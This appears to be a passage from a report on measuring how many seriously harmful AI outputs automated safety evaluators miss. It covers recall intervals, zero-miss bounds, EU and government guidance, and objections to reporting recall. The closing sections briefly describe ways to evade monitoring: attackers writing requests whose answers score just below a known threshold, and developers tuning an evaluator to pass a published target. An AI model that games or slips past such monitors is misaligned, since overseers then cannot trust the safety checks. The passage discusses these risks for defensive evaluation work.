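The ranges account only for uncertainty about the misses, so ranges that covered all the uncertainty would be somewhat wider. The overall recall of 75% could badly mislead a reader who cares most about chemical weapons, but a single miss is too little evidence to establish that recall for that type is 20%. The developer should report this type as "not estimable" and either label many more outputs about chemistry or support that part of the case in another way.

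### Which claims the example supports

Finding two tail items among 2,000 unflagged outputs implies that about 1,000 in every million outputs are seriously harmful and go unnoticed, with an upper limit of about 3,600 per million. Some claims pass at that limit, some fail even at the lower end of the interval, and the rest remain undecided.

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of outputs are seriously harmful | Supported | The upper limit is about 0.7% |
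| At most 0.5% of outputs are seriously harmful | Undecided | The estimate is 0.4%, but the upper limit is about 0.7% |
| The evaluator catches at least 40% of the tail | Supported | The lower limit is 46% |
| The evaluator catches at least 90% of the tail | Undecided | The estimate is 75%, but recall could be as high as 96% |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 unflagged outputs are seriously harmful | Defeated | The lower limit is 1.2 in 10,000 |
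| No serious harm goes unnoticed | Defeated | People found two examples |

An undecided claim can't support a release, because the developer has to show that the system is safe. But the claim hasn't been shown to be false, and more labels might settle it.

Whether a supported claim is good enough depends on the harm. A company might accept 3,600 unnoticed insults per million outputs but not 3,600 working recipes for a poison. For catastrophic risks, sampling outputs can provide only a small part of the argument, and most of the case would have to rest on evidence about what people can do with harmful outputs. For example, Buhl and colleagues use an illustrative objective of keeping the yearly probability of an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 1 in 10 million. If a service produced a million outputs a year and 3,600 harmful ones went unnoticed, meeting that objective would require each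 to have less than about a 1 in 36 billion chance of causing such an event.

### Zero events in twenty

Finding no misses also leaves uncertainty about the miss rate. Zhu and Chang (2026) illustrate the same problem with false alarms in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, a protocol for reporting evaluations. They tested how often a program that looks for faults in a simulated decision-making system reported a fault in a component that had none. It made no such error in the 20 components with enough data, but they still report a one-sided 95% upper limit of 13.9% on the error rate.

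The limit comes from solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, the calculation behind the rule of three. Even if the true error rate were 10%, a test of 20 components would find no errors about 12% of the time. The program passed because Zhu and Chang had set the tolerance at 20% in advance, and at that tolerance 14 error-free components would have been enough.

These errors were false alarms in a simulator, but the same arithmetic applies to missed harms. If an evaluator catches 20 of 20 tail items, its recall could still be as low as 86%. Lowering the upper limit on the miss rate to 1% would take about 300 tail items with no misses, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000.

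The result also depends on what counts as one observation. Zhu and Chang tested the components under several levels of demand, which gave 54 combinations. With no errors in 54, the limit would be 5.4%, but results for the same component are related, so they based their main claim on the 20 components. Many AI safety tests have the same problem. For example, the MLCommons panel's error rates came from 859 responses to 15 original requests, so they are less certain than they would be with 859 independent responses.

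The protocol has three rules, and each suggests a practice for AI evaluators:

- Refuse to score a case when there is too little data. Zhu and Chang left out 17 of 72 combinations on this ground and reported them as not evaluated. A type of harm with almost no labelled tail items needs the same treatment.
- Report separate conclusions separately. Their table of results pairs each claim with an inference that readers must not draw from it. For tail recall, one such pair could be "the evaluator caught 75% of severe outputs in October" and "not evidence about how often the next model produces them".
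- Refresh the reference data when conditions change. Their change detector raised 29 alarms in 45 fault-free samples, which looks like a false-alarm rate of 64%. But all 29 came from samples in which demand had changed, and it raised none in the 15 where demand matched the reference data.

Zhu and Chang tested only whether the refresh procedure ran correctly, not whether new reference data would restore the program's accuracy. For an AI evaluator, the equivalent of a refresh is labeling a new sample. Suppose a team labels 2,000 unflagged outputs every month and usually finds about two tail items. If it investigates whenever it finds five or more, it will raise a false alarm in about 5% of months and have about a 70% chance of detecting a tripled miss rate in the first month.

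### What rules and official guidance require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains the most detailed public rules. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

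Under the safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, developers must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. Several of its requirements bear on evaluators:

- Developers must justify why the risks are acceptable and include a safety margin for uncertainties, such as the historical accuracy of similar assessments. The lower limit on recall could be a basis for this margin.
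- They must describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A change in the evaluator, or in the kind of outputs it scores, could be one of them.
- They must explain how they scored each evaluation and provide at least five random samples of its inputs and outputs.
- They must test how well their safeguards work, including against people trying to defeat them.

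None of these requirements covers the evaluator's recall. Five random samples are also far too few to reveal misses. If one output in 1,000 were a miss, the chance of finding one among the five would be only 0.5%. But the AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, so it could request 2,000 unflagged outputs from a test, have its own experts label them, and estimate the number of misses without relying on the developer's figures.

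Official testing guidance covers graders more directly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of AI testing bodies from nine national governments and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The guide advises testers to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, report uncertainty, record the settings, and keep the logs of both the judge and the model. For risk assessment, it suggests worst-case statistics instead of average accuracy.

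A tester could follow this advice and still learn almost nothing about tail recall, because a representative sample of ordinary size contains hardly any severe cases. The guide mentions recall as something a hiring tool might prioritise to avoid missing strong candidates, but it doesn't call for a grader's recall on severe outputs. It also focuses on capability tests and omits tests of safeguards and of how often models misbehave, where a grader's misses matter most.

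American guidance is at an earlier stage. NIST sought comments on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until 31 March 2026. Another NIST publication presents statistical models for the uncertainty of benchmark scores and tests them on 22 language models. Better uncertainty intervals for a model's score are useful, but they don't correct for a grader that makes the same mistake on every model.

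Published results also don't report recall on severe cases separately. Anthropic's figure of almost 90% for its conversation screen combined severe cases with moderate ones, and the MLCommons panel's miss rate covers all hazardous responses. Readers of a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model, can look for the number of unflagged outputs that people labelled. Without that number, a low reported rate of harm may only mean that the evaluator flagged few outputs.

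### Objections to reporting recall

Numbers can make a weak argument look rigorous. Goemans and colleagues chose not to use a numerical risk threshold because it "would suggest a level of calculability and rigour that is currently not within reach." They were concerned with the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure directly. Recall is easier to measure because it is a share of outputs that people can label. Barrett and colleagues also found it hard to justify numerical confidence levels, but concluded that working them out improves a safety case.

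The objection is still partly right, because an interval of 46% to 96% covers only sampling error. It doesn't include labellers' mistakes, changes in traffic or a badly chosen definition of the tail, so the true uncertainty is larger. The developer should list these next to the interval. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) offers a table for this that gives the status and severity of each doubt about a safety case. An open doubt in the table means that the case needs more evidence or argument, not that it fails.

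Cautious limits can also cause unnecessary alarm. In the example, using the upper limit means assuming 3,600 unnoticed harmful outputs per million, when the best estimate is 1,000. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies needlessly. Reporting the estimate beside the limit helps, and labelling more outputs brings the two closer. If people labelled 10,000 unflagged outputs and found 10 tail items, the estimated recall would still be 75%, but the lower limit would rise from 46% to 62%.

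At the rates in RAND's grading pilot, having three people label each of the 2,200 outputs in the example would cost about $42,000, and increasing the unflagged sample to 10,000 would bring the total to about $195,000. Specialists in chemistry or medicine would charge more than the administrative assistants in that pilot. This is a modest price for a company that serves millions of people when a release depends on the result, but an academic group or a small company may have to label fewer outputs and report a wider interval.

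Labelling can also harm the people who do it, since severe outputs may include graphic violence or encouragement to suicide. But most of the outputs they label to measure misses are harmless. In the example, the 2,000 unflagged outputs contained 2 tail items, while the 200 flagged ones contained 120. Labelling only 100 of the flagged outputs would roughly halve the number of severe items people had to read and barely increase the uncertainty in the recall estimate.

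A more serious objection is that nobody can label a harm they don't recognise. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues call inputs "black swans" if they cause catastrophic misbehaviour and are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in deployment. Even if a new kind of harm did appear in the sample, both the evaluator and the labellers could miss it. No recall figure covers such cases, and the developer should say so. Giving labellers an "other serious harm" option would catch some of them. For novel cyberattacks, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a plan to revise the safety case. They acknowledge that harm could occur faster than anyone could respond, and that companies have strong incentives not to shut a model down.

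Feakins and colleagues go further, arguing that developers shouldn't treat a system as safe merely because release tests found no problems. Aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and tests are only part of the evidence. On this view, even excellent recall is no substitute for removing dangerous material from the training data or limiting what the model can do.

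Finally, a published threshold may become a target. If regulators required 90% recall, a developer could choose an easier definition of the tail or adjust the evaluator until it passed on a familiar test set. Developers can guard against this by fixing the definition in advance, choosing the evaluator's threshold on different data from those used to measure recall, and drawing a fresh random sample for every report. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people from outside the company also look for flaws in the case, and these reviewers could choose the sample. Attackers who knew the evaluator's exact threshold could also try to write requests whose answers score just below it. Developers can address this more simply by publishing the recall and flag rate but giving the exact threshold only to auditors and regulators.
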